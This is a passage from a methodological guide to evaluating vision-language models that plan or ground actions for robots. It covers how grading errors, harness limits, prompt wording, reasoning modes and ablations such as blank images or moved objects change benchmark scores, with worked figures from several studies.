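The corrected success rate is S(1 − a) + (1 − S)b, where S is the reported success rate, a is the share of passes that should have been failures, and b is the share of failures that should have been passes. With a reported rate of 10%, no false passes and 5% of failures scored wrongly, the corrected rate is 14.5%. When most episodes fail, even a small share of wrongly failed episodes can therefore change the success rate substantially. If a check of 50 failures finds no errors, an error rate as high as about 6% is still plausible, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks without an error.

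Besides the random samples, reviewing tasks that every model fails, episodes where the agent's claim differs from the verdict, and results just outside a threshold is also useful. Answer keys need checking too. Huang and colleagues excluded four camera questions with invalid reference values and corrected five answers about images that the software had displayed the wrong way round.

A tolerance can also be too strict. The Arena counts a numerical answer as correct only if it is within a millionth of the correct value. Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates of object sizes were off by about 5% on average, yet only 11% of them counted as correct. Huang and colleagues also report the average errors, which makes the mismatch between error and score easy to spot.

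Finally, the builder has to state in advance how crashes, missing records and invalid actions count. The Arena keeps every assigned episode in the denominator and scores crashes and missing records as failures. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded at 45 of 182 robot-arm tasks, or 24.7%, but nine of the tasks had no records, and excluding them would have raised the rate to 26.0%. The stricter count prevents anyone from improving a score by losing the difficult episodes, but it also counts faults against the model that may lie with the provider or the test software. Publishing the number of episodes that ended for each reason lets readers calculate both rates. If the builder reruns crashed episodes, the decision should not depend on how well the model was doing before the crash.

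Invalid actions are usually the model's fault, but the benchmark's rules determine how much they affect its score. In the Arena's CALVIN episodes, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote code with syntax errors in 95 of 200 rounds, and each of those rounds counted towards its limit. A benchmark that let the model correct its syntax without using up a round would give it nearly twice as many chances to move the robot.

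## How the model's role, the prompt and the budget change the score

The harness is the software that writes the prompts, passes on feedback and enforces limits. Its designers make many decisions, such as whether a syntax error uses up one of the model's turns, and these can affect the score more than the choice of model does. GPT-4's average success rate on DKPROMPT's five chores ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on what the harness used it for. Replacing GPT-4 with Gemini 1.5 or Claude 3 in the best method made a smaller difference.

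### One model under several methods

Zhang and colleagues tested seven methods that used GPT-4 and compared them with the blind classical planner. In one method, GPT-4 wrote the plan itself, using a prompt that gave the domain knowledge in ordinary language. In the other six, a classical planner chose the actions and GPT-4 answered questions about the camera image. The averages give each chore equal weight.

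| GPT-4's job | Question | Successful trials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plan | None | 3 of 115 | 2.2% |
| None (blind classical planner) | None | 21 of 131 | 17.1% |
| Judge whether the next action is possible | "Is it possible to … here?" | 37 of 108 | 35.9% |
| Check the next action's preconditions | One per precondition, such as "Is cabinet open?" | 41 of 97 | 41.5% |
| Judge whether the last action worked | "Did the robot successfully …?" | 51 of 98 | 51.8% |
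| Check the last action's effects | One per effect, in the same style | 51 of 101 | 53.0% |
| Judge the action before and after | Both questions about the whole action | 51 of 96 | 54.0% |
| Check preconditions and effects | All questions about single predicates | 67 of 101 | 66.5% |

The software builds the predicate questions from templates, which explains their odd grammar. One example in the paper reads "Is cup inview agent?; Is cup inside cabinet?; Is cabinet open?" GPT-4 had to answer all three at once, with semicolons between the answers and no explanation.

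Zhang and colleagues argue that questions about single predicates work better because an action's name carries less information than its preconditions and effects. If the answer to "Did the robot successfully grasp the knife?" is no, the knife could be on the countertop or on the floor, and the planner needs that information.

The scores only partly support this argument. When the software checked only after each action, asking about every effect scored barely higher than asking one question about success (53.0% against 51.8%). The gain was clearer, from 54.0% to 66.5%, when the software checked both before and after each action. But this gain is uncertain, because with about 100 trials per method the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 27 points. Boiling water contributed most to the gain, with 12 successes in 18 trials against 8 in 20.

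The case for checking both before and after each action is stronger, as the egg chore shows. Its last action, the cut, works half the time. If the software checks only preconditions, it does not detect a failed cut, because no further action follows. The robot can then succeed in at most 50% of episodes, even if GPT-4 answers every question correctly and the planner can recover a dropped knife once it has recorded the drop.

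If the software checks only effects, it detects a failed cut and the planner calls for another. But it can miss the loss of the knife, because neither finding the egg nor cutting it has a listed effect on what the robot is holding. The robot would then go on "cutting" with an empty hand. As in the earlier egg calculation, its chance of keeping the knife until the cut works is:

0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6

The observed results were 11 of 20 (55%) when checking only preconditions and 10 of 15 (67%) when checking only effects, close to the limits of 50% and 60%. With both checks, neither limit applies, and the robot halved the egg in 15 of 20 trials (75%).

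#### What the 2.2% measures

For Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4's poor result as a planner was a reason to combine language models with classical planning. Merler and colleagues object that the two methods were tested under different conditions. GPT-4 as planner ran open loop, while the classical planner in the rival method replanned whenever a check failed.

A fairer comparison is with the blind classical planner, which also ran open loop and reached only 17.1% with correct plans. Dividing GPT-4's 2.2% by 17.1% suggests that it wrote a workable plan about one time in eight. Three successes are too few for a precise estimate, but they still suggest that GPT-4 planned poorly. Much of the 64-point gap to the best method, however, comes from that method's chance to recover.

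### Planner and grounder under the same rules

In *ViPlan*, both kinds of system run closed loop and receive equivalent facts about objects that are out of view. Merler and colleagues tested four versions of each on 75 Blocksworld problems and 75 household tasks. "Memory" means that, after a failed precondition or an impossible action, the prompt also contains the attempted action and the model's earlier answers about it. The figures are average success rates for five open models, in percent:

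| Method | Blocksworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, full plan at every turn | 7 | 39 |
| Planner, full plan, reasoning first | 10 | 23 |
| Planner, next action only | 7 | 41 |
| Planner, next action, reasoning first | 14 | 35 |
| Grounder | 47 | 4 |
| Grounder, reasoning first | 44 | 6 |
| Grounder with memory | 47 | 5 |
| Grounder with memory, reasoning first | 45 | 5 |
| All planner versions | 9 | 34 |
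| All grounder versions | 46 | 5 |

Neither role is better in general. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 both did better as grounders in Blocksworld and as planners in the household. Grounders did well where they could read the predicates accurately, and in the household they often couldn't. A model that chose its own actions there could rely on common sense and the text about hidden objects, and one model planned as well with blank images as with real ones.

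The overall averages are 22% for planners and 25% for grounders, but that order depends on the mix of tasks. If w is the share of tasks that come from Blocksworld, the two roles tie when:

9w + 34(1 − w) = 46w + 5(1 − w), so w ≈ 0.44

When half of the tasks come from Blocksworld, the grounders score slightly higher overall than the planners. If the benchmark had one Blocksworld problem for every two household tasks, the planners would score higher, even with the same models.

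The variations within each role mattered much less. Memory made almost no difference. Naming only the next action did about as well as writing a full plan, although on the hard household tasks it succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 18% for full plans. Merler and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed and warn against ranking methods on such small differences.

#### Why one grounder scored 66.5% and another 5%

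DKPROMPT's best method is also a grounder for household chores. The gap between 66.5% and 5% may come from differences in the harnesses as well as in the models and chores.

DKPROMPT's planner starts from a state description taken from the simulator. In *ViPlan*, the VLM has to fill in every visible predicate from the first image, so the planner may start with false beliefs. The VLM in *ViPlan* also has to judge whether an object is in the robot's hand, which DKPROMPT's simulator reports. DKPROMPT's prompt lets the VLM answer "skip" when it is unsure, but *ViPlan* requires a yes or no, so a guess about a half-hidden drawer can overwrite a correct belief.

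None of these studies ran both harnesses with the same model and chores, so it is impossible to divide the 61 points among these causes. A benchmark builder could measure each cause's share by adding one kind of help at a time to *ViPlan*'s grounder, starting with the "skip" option, which only requires changing the prompt and how the software handles the answer.

### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, is one of the most common changes to a prompt. In *ViPlan*'s household tasks, it reduced the success rate for full plans from 39% to 23%. In Blocksworld, it helped the planners slightly. It made little difference to the grounders in either domain.

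Part of the loss came from the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Qwen3-VL 32B sometimes repeated itself until it reached that limit. In one Blocksworld example, a model's output contained the same paragraph of reasoning 24 times and never reached a plan. Merler and colleagues reran Qwen3-VL 32B on the household tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The share of answers that were cut off fell from about 8% to 2%, and the model's success rate rose from 20% to 35%. But this raised the five-model average only from 23% to 26%. The other four models had stayed within the original limit, typically using 250 to 400 tokens.

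The output format may also have contributed to the loss. The prompt required the model to put its reasoning inside the same JSON object as the plan. JSON is a structured text format, and one misplaced quotation mark can make it unreadable to software. Several paragraphs of reasoning give a model more opportunities for such a mistake than a bare list of actions. Merler and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL 32B and InternVL3.5 38B, the most recent of the five models, were especially prone to formatting errors. A run with the reasoning placed before the JSON object would show how much of the loss was due to the format.

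The 16-point drop probably also overstates the effect on a typical model. When Merler and colleagues compared all the models from their preliminary tests, reasoning reduced full-plan success in the household by 7 points on simple tasks, 6.5 on medium ones and 4 on hard ones. Some of the difference is because weak models scored low even without reasoning, so their scores couldn't fall far. Selection may explain more of it, because the five models were chosen for their scores without reasoning on the same tasks, and a lucky run would have made a model more likely to be included.

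#### Built-in thinking

*Plan-Bench*, by contrast, found that thinking improved accuracy. It tested ten models with their built-in thinking mode on and off. The average gain from thinking was 31.1 percentage points on multi-step planning, 19.4 on questions about sequences of events and 15.2 on spatial questions. Every model improved overall, from 4.9 points for Gemma 4 12B to 32.6 for Kimi-K3. The only decline in any category was 1.5 points, for the small Qwen3.5-2B on spatial questions.

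The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | *ViPlan* | *Plan-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reasoning | An instruction in the prompt | A mode that the model's developer built in |
| Token limit | 1,024, with one rerun at 4,096 | 16,384 for most models |
| Form of the answer | Reasoning and plan in one JSON object | A short final answer |
| Handling of format errors | Software cannot use the answer | A language model judges the meaning and ignores punctuation |
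| Task | Choose actions repeatedly, with feedback | Answer one question, with no feedback |

A thinking mode is likely to work better than an instruction to think step by step, because developers train models to use it. The longer limit matters too, as the Qwen3-VL rerun shows. For the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models, *Plan-Bench*'s software also added a second pass of up to 512 tokens, in which the model extracted its final answer from what it had already written. Long reasoning was therefore much less likely to end without an answer.

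The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task. A *Plan-Bench* planning question may require ten correct steps in a single answer, so it helps to check all ten before answering. In *ViPlan*, the model replans after every step, so it can still succeed after a mistake in the seventh step if it corrects the mistake in time.

*Plan-Bench*'s 31.1-point difference between thinking on and off may overstate the benefit of thinking over normal use, because its prompt includes the instruction "Answer directly. Do not explain your reasoning." With thinking off, a model that follows this instruction cannot work out a route or an order of moves in writing before it answers. Without the instruction, it might write out its steps and recover part of the difference.

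For current models, the evidence supports using thinking modes with a high token limit, at least for planning, but not adding "think step by step" to a robot's prompt without testing it. Peng and colleagues also found that reasoning helped two models to plan but made them worse at aiming the camera and navigating.

Asking a model to review its answers can lower its score. Huang and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 27B reconsider its answers to 18 spatial questions. It corrected one wrong answer and changed two right answers to wrong ones. When it received enlarged crops of the images for the review, it corrected two wrong answers and made four right ones wrong.

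### Feedback, examples and images

The rest of the prompt consists mostly of information, such as the outcome of earlier actions, worked examples and images. In *EmbodiedBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed or changed these one at a time. The benchmark has 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. They tested most of these changes on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the results are best read as a guide to which settings need testing.

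On 50 basic household tasks, GPT-4o completed 64% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72% with the default feedback from the environment, which reported invalid actions and possible reasons for them. Without that feedback, the rates fell by 10 and 8 points, or five and four tasks. Either drop could be chance, but the fact that both models got worse is some evidence that the feedback helped.

Worked examples in text affected GPT-4o's success rate far more than images did. The prompt normally contained ten examples, and the success rate fell to around 40% when they were removed. GPT-4o completed 62% of the same 50 tasks when it had the examples but no images.

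Examples in the prompt can raise a model's score in two ways, and a benchmark builder should find out which one is responsible. They show the model the required format and the names of the skills, which is harmless, but they can also reveal part of the solution. If an example plan for heating a potato is to open the microwave, put the potato inside, close the door and switch it on, a model can produce a plan for heating a cup of water by replacing "potato" with "cup". Examples from an unrelated chore would still teach the format without supplying the plan.

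The image settings mattered most when the model controlled a robot arm directly. Yang and colleagues tested these settings on 48 basic tasks, where the software normally drew numbered boxes around the objects. Removing the boxes reduced GPT-4o's success rate from 39.6% to 27.1% and Claude's from 37.5% to 29.2%. Adding images to the text-only worked examples raised Claude's rate by 16.7 points, or eight tasks.

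More visual information sometimes made results worse. Images of 500 by 500 pixels worked better than 300 by 300 or 700 by 700, and adding the two previous camera images often led the models to misidentify the current state. This isn't a general rule, because Yuan and colleagues' specially trained model failed completely without its recent observations and actions.

Feedback is the setting most likely to make a comparison between methods unfair. In DKPROMPT, GPT-4 received no feedback when it was the planner. *ViPlan*'s planners receive feedback on whether an action failed, and *EmbodiedBench*'s may also receive the reason. AsgardBench showed how much the reason alone can reveal. Planner scores from these benchmarks are therefore not comparable with each other, even when the model and the chores are similar.

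### Wording and output format

Two prompts with the same information can still differ in how they express it. *EmbodiedBench* gives some idea of the effect, because it groups its tasks by the style of the instruction. The plain group names objects directly. A second group describes them indirectly, so that a refrigerator becomes "a receptacle that can keep food fresh for several days". A third surrounds the request with extra context, some of it irrelevant. These are the success rates in percent for the household tasks in two simulators, AI2-THOR and Habitat:

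| Model | AI2-THOR: plain | Indirect | Extra context | Habitat: plain | Indirect | Extra context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 54 | 68 | 86 | 44 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 66 | 76 | 96 | 68 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70 | 64 | 72 | 92 | 52 | 48 |

In AI2-THOR, scores for other instruction styles were within 10 points of those for plain instructions, and extra context did not seem to lower scores. In Habitat, scores were 28 to 42 points lower with indirect descriptions than with plain instructions, and 18 to 44 points lower with extra context. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-4o on plain instructions in Habitat but lower on instructions with extra context.

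Each group has its own 50 tasks, so some of these differences may come from the tasks instead of the wording. MAGMA-Bench tests the effect of wording more cleanly because it uses reworded versions of the same episode.

The answer format can also change a score. In one section of the Embodied Agent Arena, a model has to mark the part of an object that a robot should use, such as a tool's handle. Huang and colleagues asked for a rectangle in one run and a polygon in another, on the same 70 cases. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct region. Nine of the ten models scored higher with polygons. GPT-6 Astra rose from 0.286 to 0.379 and Gemini 4 Argon from 0.356 to 0.441, while Qwen 3.5 397B fell from 0.116 to 0.092.

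Most of this gain may not reflect better perception, because a polygon can follow the outline of a curved handle, while even the best possible rectangle includes some background. The format changed the absolute scores but had little effect on the ranking, in which only GPT-6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max traded places. This test measured how well models mark regions, and the output format could affect planning scores differently, because a misplaced bracket can invalidate a whole plan.

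#### How much spread is chance

Suppose that a builder writes five versions of a prompt and tests each on 50 episodes. The scores will differ even if all five are equally good. For a true success rate p and n episodes, the typical random error of each score is:

σ = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The average gap between the best and the worst of five equally good prompts is about 2.33σ, and the best will exceed the true rate by about 1.16σ. With a true success rate of 50%, this gives:

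| Episodes per prompt | Gap between best and worst | Excess of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 points | 8 points |
| 200 | 8 points | 4 points |
| 800 | 4 points | 2 points |

A 16-point spread between prompts on 50 episodes is not evidence that wording matters. A team that tries five prompts on the test tasks and publishes the best result can expect to gain 8 points by luck alone. If it gives a rival method only one prompt, the comparison is biased by 8 points toward the team's own method.

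Testing every prompt with the same starting states and the same schedule of failures reduces the random part of the spread in scores. The builder can then count the episodes in which one prompt succeeded and another failed, which is more informative than comparing two averages.

### Limits on rounds, tokens and time

Every benchmark has to stop an episode at some point, and an otherwise capable model may fail because it needed one more attempt. Random failures make this effect easy to calculate. Suppose that a perfect agent halves the egg, that every grasp and every cut works half the time, and that a failure leaves everything in place. The agent needs two "find" actions plus as many grasps and cuts as it takes. Its chance of finishing within n actions is:

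P(n) = 1 − (n − 1) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻²

| Limit on actions | Success rate of a perfect agent |
|---|---|
| 4 | 25% |
| 6 | 69% |
| 8 | 89% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 12 | 99% |

A limit of 1.5 times the plan length may be adequate in a simulator where valid actions always work. Here it would allow only six actions, and a perfect agent would fail nearly a third of episodes. A builder can run the oracle with random failures on and set a limit that the oracle almost never reaches.

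Real harnesses have several limits at once. These are the Arena's for its planning tasks, where a round is one turn in which the model writes and runs a piece of code:

| Source of the tasks | Rounds | Tokens | Environment steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED and ALFWorld | 8 | 320,000 | 120 | 20 minutes |
| ScienceWorld and DiscoveryWorld | 8 | 320,000 | 100 | 20 minutes |
| VirtualHome | 8 | 320,000 | 16 | 20 minutes |
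| HumanCLAW | 101 | 2,000,000 | 100 | 3 hours |

One round can contain many actions, so a model that writes several steps at a time can finish a long chore in eight rounds, but one that checks the result of every action can take only eight actions. The limit therefore favours models that act for long stretches without checking, which is a questionable approach in an open world.

An episode ends at the first limit it reaches, so the other limits may not matter. In a ScienceWorld task that involved finding an animal, DeepSeek's model spent three of its eight rounds inspecting its surroundings and ran out of rounds with 89 environment steps unused. In a BEHAVIOR-1K chore with a toolbox, Gemini 4 Argon reached its 640,000-token limit after 37.5 of its 180 minutes. More time would not have helped in either case.

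More rounds help only if the model uses them well. In HumanCLAW, Gemini 4 Argon searched for a plant for 73 rounds, using 1.95 million tokens, and never found it. Most of those tokens were input. In the seven HumanCLAW episodes that Huang and colleagues examined, input made up at least 98% of the tokens because the harness resent the accumulated history at each turn. A token limit can therefore penalise a long episode even when the model writes very little.

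Whether an episode succeeds can depend heavily on the numbers in the table. On one task, Gemini 4 Argon reached a chair in 17 rounds, using 158,000 tokens. DeepSeek's model needed 65 rounds and 938,000 tokens but was slightly faster, taking 406 seconds against 437. Both would have failed under the eight-round limit that applies to the other planning tasks.

HumanCLAW's generous limits also distort any total of the computation used on failed tasks. HumanCLAW contributes 13 of the Arena's 157 planning tasks but accounts for 82% of the tokens that GPT-6 Astra used on failed planning tasks. Failed tasks made up 55.5% of Astra's planning tokens with HumanCLAW included and 19.4% without it.

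Limits on reasoning are less visible. Huang and colleagues set the reasoning effort to maximum for GPT-6 Sol and to high for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but did not specify it for the other models. Astra completed far more planning tasks than Sol (80.3% against 44.6%) despite its lower setting, so the difference in effort does not explain its lead. When two models are only a few points apart, however, a difference in effort could change which one ranks higher.

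### A protocol for prompts and limits

Before testing, the builder should set aside some tasks for writing prompts, ideally in rooms that the test does not use. Every method should get the same number of attempts at a good prompt on these tasks, including those the builder expects to lose. The prompts should then stay fixed once the test begins. Models should also be chosen on the set-aside tasks. Merler and colleagues selected their five models on the test tasks and acknowledge that the scores may be optimistic as a result.

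Every method should get the same observations, the same facts about hidden objects and the same feedback after a failed action. Most importantly, if one method can replan, the others must be able to as well. Equal treatment is sometimes impossible, for example when a grounder needs a complete initial state and a planner does not. In that case, an extra run can give the planner that state as text.

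A reasonable minimum is three to five wordings of each prompt, which should contain the same information and run on the same episodes. The report should give each method's average and range, along with the range that chance alone would produce. If method A scores between 48% and 61% and method B between 55% and 63%, the builder can't claim that B is better just because its best prompt scored higher.

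At least one run should have much looser limits on rounds and tokens. If doubling both raises one model from 40% to 60% and leaves another at 45%, the original ranking depended on the budget. The log should also record which limit ended each episode, and the results should include each model's reasoning setting.

Finally, the builder should publish the full prompts, including the examples, the question templates and the text that accompanies a failure. Merler and colleagues did, and their prompts contain details that a summary would leave out. The household planner's prompt includes a useful hint that if an object is still out of reach, "you might need to open a container". The Blocksworld planner's prompt includes an instruction to "correctly evaluate the question based on the image", although it contains no question. The same sentence appears in the grounder's prompt, where it makes sense,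 so it was probably copied by mistake. It may not have affected the planners' 9%, but anyone with the published prompt can delete the sentence and rerun the test.

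## Testing whether success depends on seeing, following instructions and planning

Rerunning a test with one thing changed is also the best way to find out what a score depends on. In a control test, the builder removes or alters one source of information, such as the camera image, keeps everything else the same and repeats the same episodes:

Drop = success rate with the information − success rate without it

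A large drop in success means that the model used the information, unless the altered input confused it. Few people send blank images to a VLM, so a model might respond oddly to one. Repeating the run with a photograph of an unrelated street would help check whether this caused the drop.

If removing information barely lowers the success rate, the model may not have used that information, or it may have had the same information from another source. For example, if the prompt states that the cup is in the cabinet and the image shows it there, removing either one may change nothing. Only a run without both would show that the model needed the cup's location.

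A benchmark needs both alterations that should change what the robot does and alterations that should not. For example, a robot should halve a brown egg the same way as a white one, but it should go somewhere else if the egg has moved. A model that ignores its camera passes every test in which the robot's behavior should stay the same.

### Blank images

Merler and colleagues replaced *ViPlan*'s camera images with blank ones and left all the text unchanged. They tested InternVL3.5 38B as a planner that writes a full plan at every turn and as a grounder. These are the numbers of tasks it completed out of 25 at each level of difficulty, with real images and then with blank ones:

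| Role and domain | Simple | Medium | Hard | All 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, Blocksworld | 10 → 3 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 16% → 4% |
| Planner, household | 11 → 16 | 2 → 2 | 5 → 0 | 24% → 24% |
| Grounder, Blocksworld | 25 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 15 → 0 | 83% → 0% |
| Grounder, household | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4% → 0% |

The grounder's performance collapsed in Blocksworld when the images were blank, which confirms that blanking them removed information the model needed. Its result on the household tasks adds little evidence, because it had succeeded only three times with the original images.

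The household planner could work without images because the prompt still described the objects that were out of view. If the task is to move a book from a closed drawer to a table, for example, the text gives the book's location, its destination and the available skills. The planner can infer from everyday knowledge that it must open the drawer first, and the software reports any action that fails. In Blocksworld, by contrast, only the image shows where the blocks are.

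Removing the images left the household average unchanged because the model completed five more simple tasks and five fewer hard ones. All five successes on hard tasks came from runs with images. If those successes had fallen at random among the 50 hard episodes, this would happen about once in 40 times, which is some evidence that the hard tasks required vision. The gain on simple tasks could easily be due to chance.

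As with rival prompts, it helps to count the episodes in which only one of the two methods succeeded. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) does this for two versions of a new training method, using robot-arm tasks with altered camera angles. For one version, 71 tasks succeeded only with the new method and nine only with the old one. For the other, the counts were 31 and 28, so the average success rates were almost equal even though 59 tasks had different outcomes.

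Testing with blank images alone cannot separate the effect of the text from that of everyday knowledge. A builder could also run the household planner with images but no text about hidden objects, and then without either the images or that text. Replacing "drawer" and "book" with invented names throughout the prompt would then remove most of the help from everyday knowledge. AsgardBench had no text about which mugs were dirty, and the best models lost at least half their successes without images.

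### A different instruction in the same scene

If a kitchen contains only a frozen pie and an oven, a robot can guess what to do without reading the instruction. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, argue that many benchmarks have this problem, because each scene allows only one sensible task. They measure it as scene entropy, the uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known. With equal numbers of training examples per task:

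H = Σ (Kₛ ÷ K) × log₂ Kₛ

Kₛ is the number of tasks that share scene s, and K is the total number of tasks. A scene with one task contributes zero. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six scene configurations, four with 16 tasks each, one with seven and one with four:

H = (64/75 × 4) + (7/75 × 2.81) + (4/75 × 2) ≈ 3.78 bits

That is equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tasks. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, has an entropy of 0.88 bits, or fewer than two equally likely tasks.

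The systems that Guo and colleagues tested are not planners that call skills. Most are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and output the robot's movements directly. The others also predict how the scene will change. Guo and colleagues trained all of them on 50 demonstrations of each task, then tested them at four levels:

- L0 repeats the training conditions.
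- L1 keeps the instruction but swaps the positions of objects.
- L2 keeps the layout but combines familiar words in a new way. A robot trained to pick up a red cube and push a blue one might have to push the red one.
- L3 changes both the layout and the instruction.

An intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place or action, even if it then fumbles. These are the averages over the four types of scene, in percent:

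| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92 | 56 | 39 | 36 |
| π0.5 with an empty instruction | 15 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| π0 | 94 | 43 | 27 | 30 |
| ACoT-VLA | 93 | 47 | 39 | 36 |
| Motus | 68 | 30 | 24 | 26 |

Without an instruction, π0.5's score at L0 fell from 92% to 15%, so it was using the instruction. But when the objects or the combination of words changed, it often went for the wrong target. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models treat an instruction as a label for a memorised task instead of working out what it means. Removing the instruction alone would not have revealed this, because a model that uses instructions as labels would also do worse without them. Motus had scored 97.7% on the original LIBERO.

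The drops also reflect narrow training. A model that has seen only one layout per task may fail in a new one for reasons largely unrelated to language. When Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 on five wordings of each instruction instead of one, its L3 score on one type of scene rose from 41.5% to 53.0%, while its L2 score barely changed. They did not test training on more layouts. In a small trial on a real robot, success fell from 20 of 40 attempts with familiar instructions to 6 of 40 with new ones, but the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

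#### Understanding a scene and acting on it

Guo and colleagues also asked the VLMs inside these systems 20 questions about objects, colours and positions. The VLM in the trained π0.5 answered three correctly, and Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19. They then built a robot policy around Qwen3-VL-4B and trained it on 16 of the tasks. Its intent score was 68% at L0 and 6% at L1, while a π0.5 trained on the same tasks scored 94% and 76%. A VLM can therefore answer almost every question about a scene correctly and still be part of a system that reaches for the wrong object. The two policies also differ in the part that produces movements and in their earlier training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the VLM.

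The equivalent test is easy to run on a VLM that chooses skills. In the egg kitchen, the builder could ask the robot to put the knife in a drawer, or to move the egg without cutting it. If the robot still halves the egg, it is acting on what it sees and ignoring the instruction. DKPROMPT's own method does not need this test because its VLM never receives the goal.

### Misleading views

A robot with several cameras, or one that keeps old images, has to work out which view matters. *Plan-Bench* tests this with 44 questions about the relative positions of objects. One image contains the answer, and the software adds zero, two or four images with misleading cues.

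With only the informative image, Qwen3.5-2B answered 93.2% of the questions correctly (41 questions) and the much larger Qwen3.8-27B answered 90.9% (40). With the misleading images added, the small model fell to 22.7% (10) and the large one to 68.2% (30). The two models would have looked equally good on the single-image test alone.

All seven models in the comparison became less accurate as misleading views were added. Larger models generally did better, but Gemma 4 31B lost more accuracy than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

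The test adds both misleading content and more images, and five images are harder to process than one even if none is misleading. Using four plain images of an empty table as the extras would separate these effects. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the misleading content would be the cause of the original drop. If accuracy fell just as far as it did with the misleading images, the model would have a general problem with multiple images, and a builder could avoid much of it by sending only the latest view. For a planner, the most realistic misleading image is probably an old one. For example, a photograph of the whole egg, taken before the cut, could lead the model to call for a second cut.

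### Changed scenes

LIBERO became a standard test for VLAs, and many models now score above 90%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. A robot could therefore succeed by repeating a memorised movement.

Researchers changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings, one at a time or in combination. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 failed almost completely when objects moved or the task changed. The best result they highlight for moved objects was π0.5's 38% on one group of tasks, where the other two models scored zero.

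One task is to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues took the bottle away, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle had been. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it reached for the salad dressing as usual.

Given these examples, the models' success on the milder tests is weak evidence of robustness. The models often did well when an object had a new colour or the instruction had new wording, but the correct movement stayed the same, so a robot could pass by repeating a memorised movement. Zhou and colleagues call this robustness illusory.

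#### Combining familiar tasks

A test of planning can combine tasks that the model already performs separately. Zhou and colleagues' robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given both tasks in a single instruction.

Longer tasks are harder even for a good planner, so the builder needs to know what drop to expect. If the two parts succeed independently, the combined rate should be:

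P(both) = P(first) × P(second)

If a model succeeds 90% of the time on each part, it should complete the combined task about 81% of the time. A result near zero means that the model lacks something beyond the separate skills. It may be unable to plan, or the first action may leave the arm in a position from which the model has never started the second. Starting some episodes with the bowl already on the stove and the arm where the first action left it would distinguish the two explanations.

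#### Results from 2026

In newer results, the drop in success ranges from mild to nearly total, depending on what changes. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports an average of 36.0% for π0 on LIBERO-PRO, rising to 40.5% with a new training method. The same model scores about 88% on the original tasks. The separate scores for the five types of change matter more than the average, because a model that scored 90% on two types and zero on the other three would also average 36%. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), the official protocol runs 200 episodes for each type of change in each group of tasks, which leaves a margin of error of up to about seven points.

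LIBERO-Plus, a related test, varies the camera, lighting, background, image noise, wording, object layout and the robot's starting position. *CogACT2* (2026) reports an overall score of 84.4% for π0.5, ranging from 73.6% with a new starting position to 96.2% with new lighting. Most of these changes keep the task the same, whereas LIBERO-PRO's new tasks require the robot to do something else. The two benchmarks' overall scores also come from different models, so comparing them does not show that memorisation has disappeared.

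Even a change in the equipment can cause failure. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), moving the camera reduced π0.5's success rate on long tasks from 92.6% to 56.0%. Another model's rate fell from 96.6% to 8.6%. These drops show how sensitive the models are to camera position, but they are little evidence of whether a robot understands its task.

All of these comparisons must use the same reasoning setting. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a VLM trained on LIBERO completed 74.4% of the original tasks at very high reasoning effort and 21.9% at low effort. If a control run used a lower setting, the success rate would drop sharply regardless of what information was removed.

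A household benchmark can use the moved-object test directly. If the cups are always in the same cabinet, the builder should move them to a shelf in half of the episodes and keep the rest of the kitchen unchanged.

### Training on the test environment

Low scores can mislead as much as high ones. In *World-aware Planning Narratives Enhance Large Vision-Language Model Planner*, Shi, Fei and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate on EmbodiedBench's ALFRED tasks from 2% to 62.7%.

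Their training data came from 16,145 example runs in ALFRED. A larger model rewrote each instruction in four ways, adding details of appearance, position or function, or making the language more indirect. It also wrote a reason for every action. The small model then trained on the original instructions first and the most demanding ones last. In tests, it received only the instruction and its camera images, with no report on whether an action had worked. These are its success rates in percent:

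| Training | All tasks | Plain instructions | Indirect descriptions | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Basic training with reasoning | 47 | 64 | 22 | 54 |
| All rewritten instructions | 58 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| Rewritten instructions, in stages | 62.7 | 66 | 62 | 70 |

Basic training accounts for 45 of the 60.7 points. The untrained model probably had much of the necessary household knowledge but hadn't learned what this environment requires, such as using the right skill names and continuing without feedback. If so, its 2% score mostly reflected unfamiliarity with the test. The rewritten instructions helped most with indirect descriptions, though this may partly be because the rewrites resemble the test's wording.

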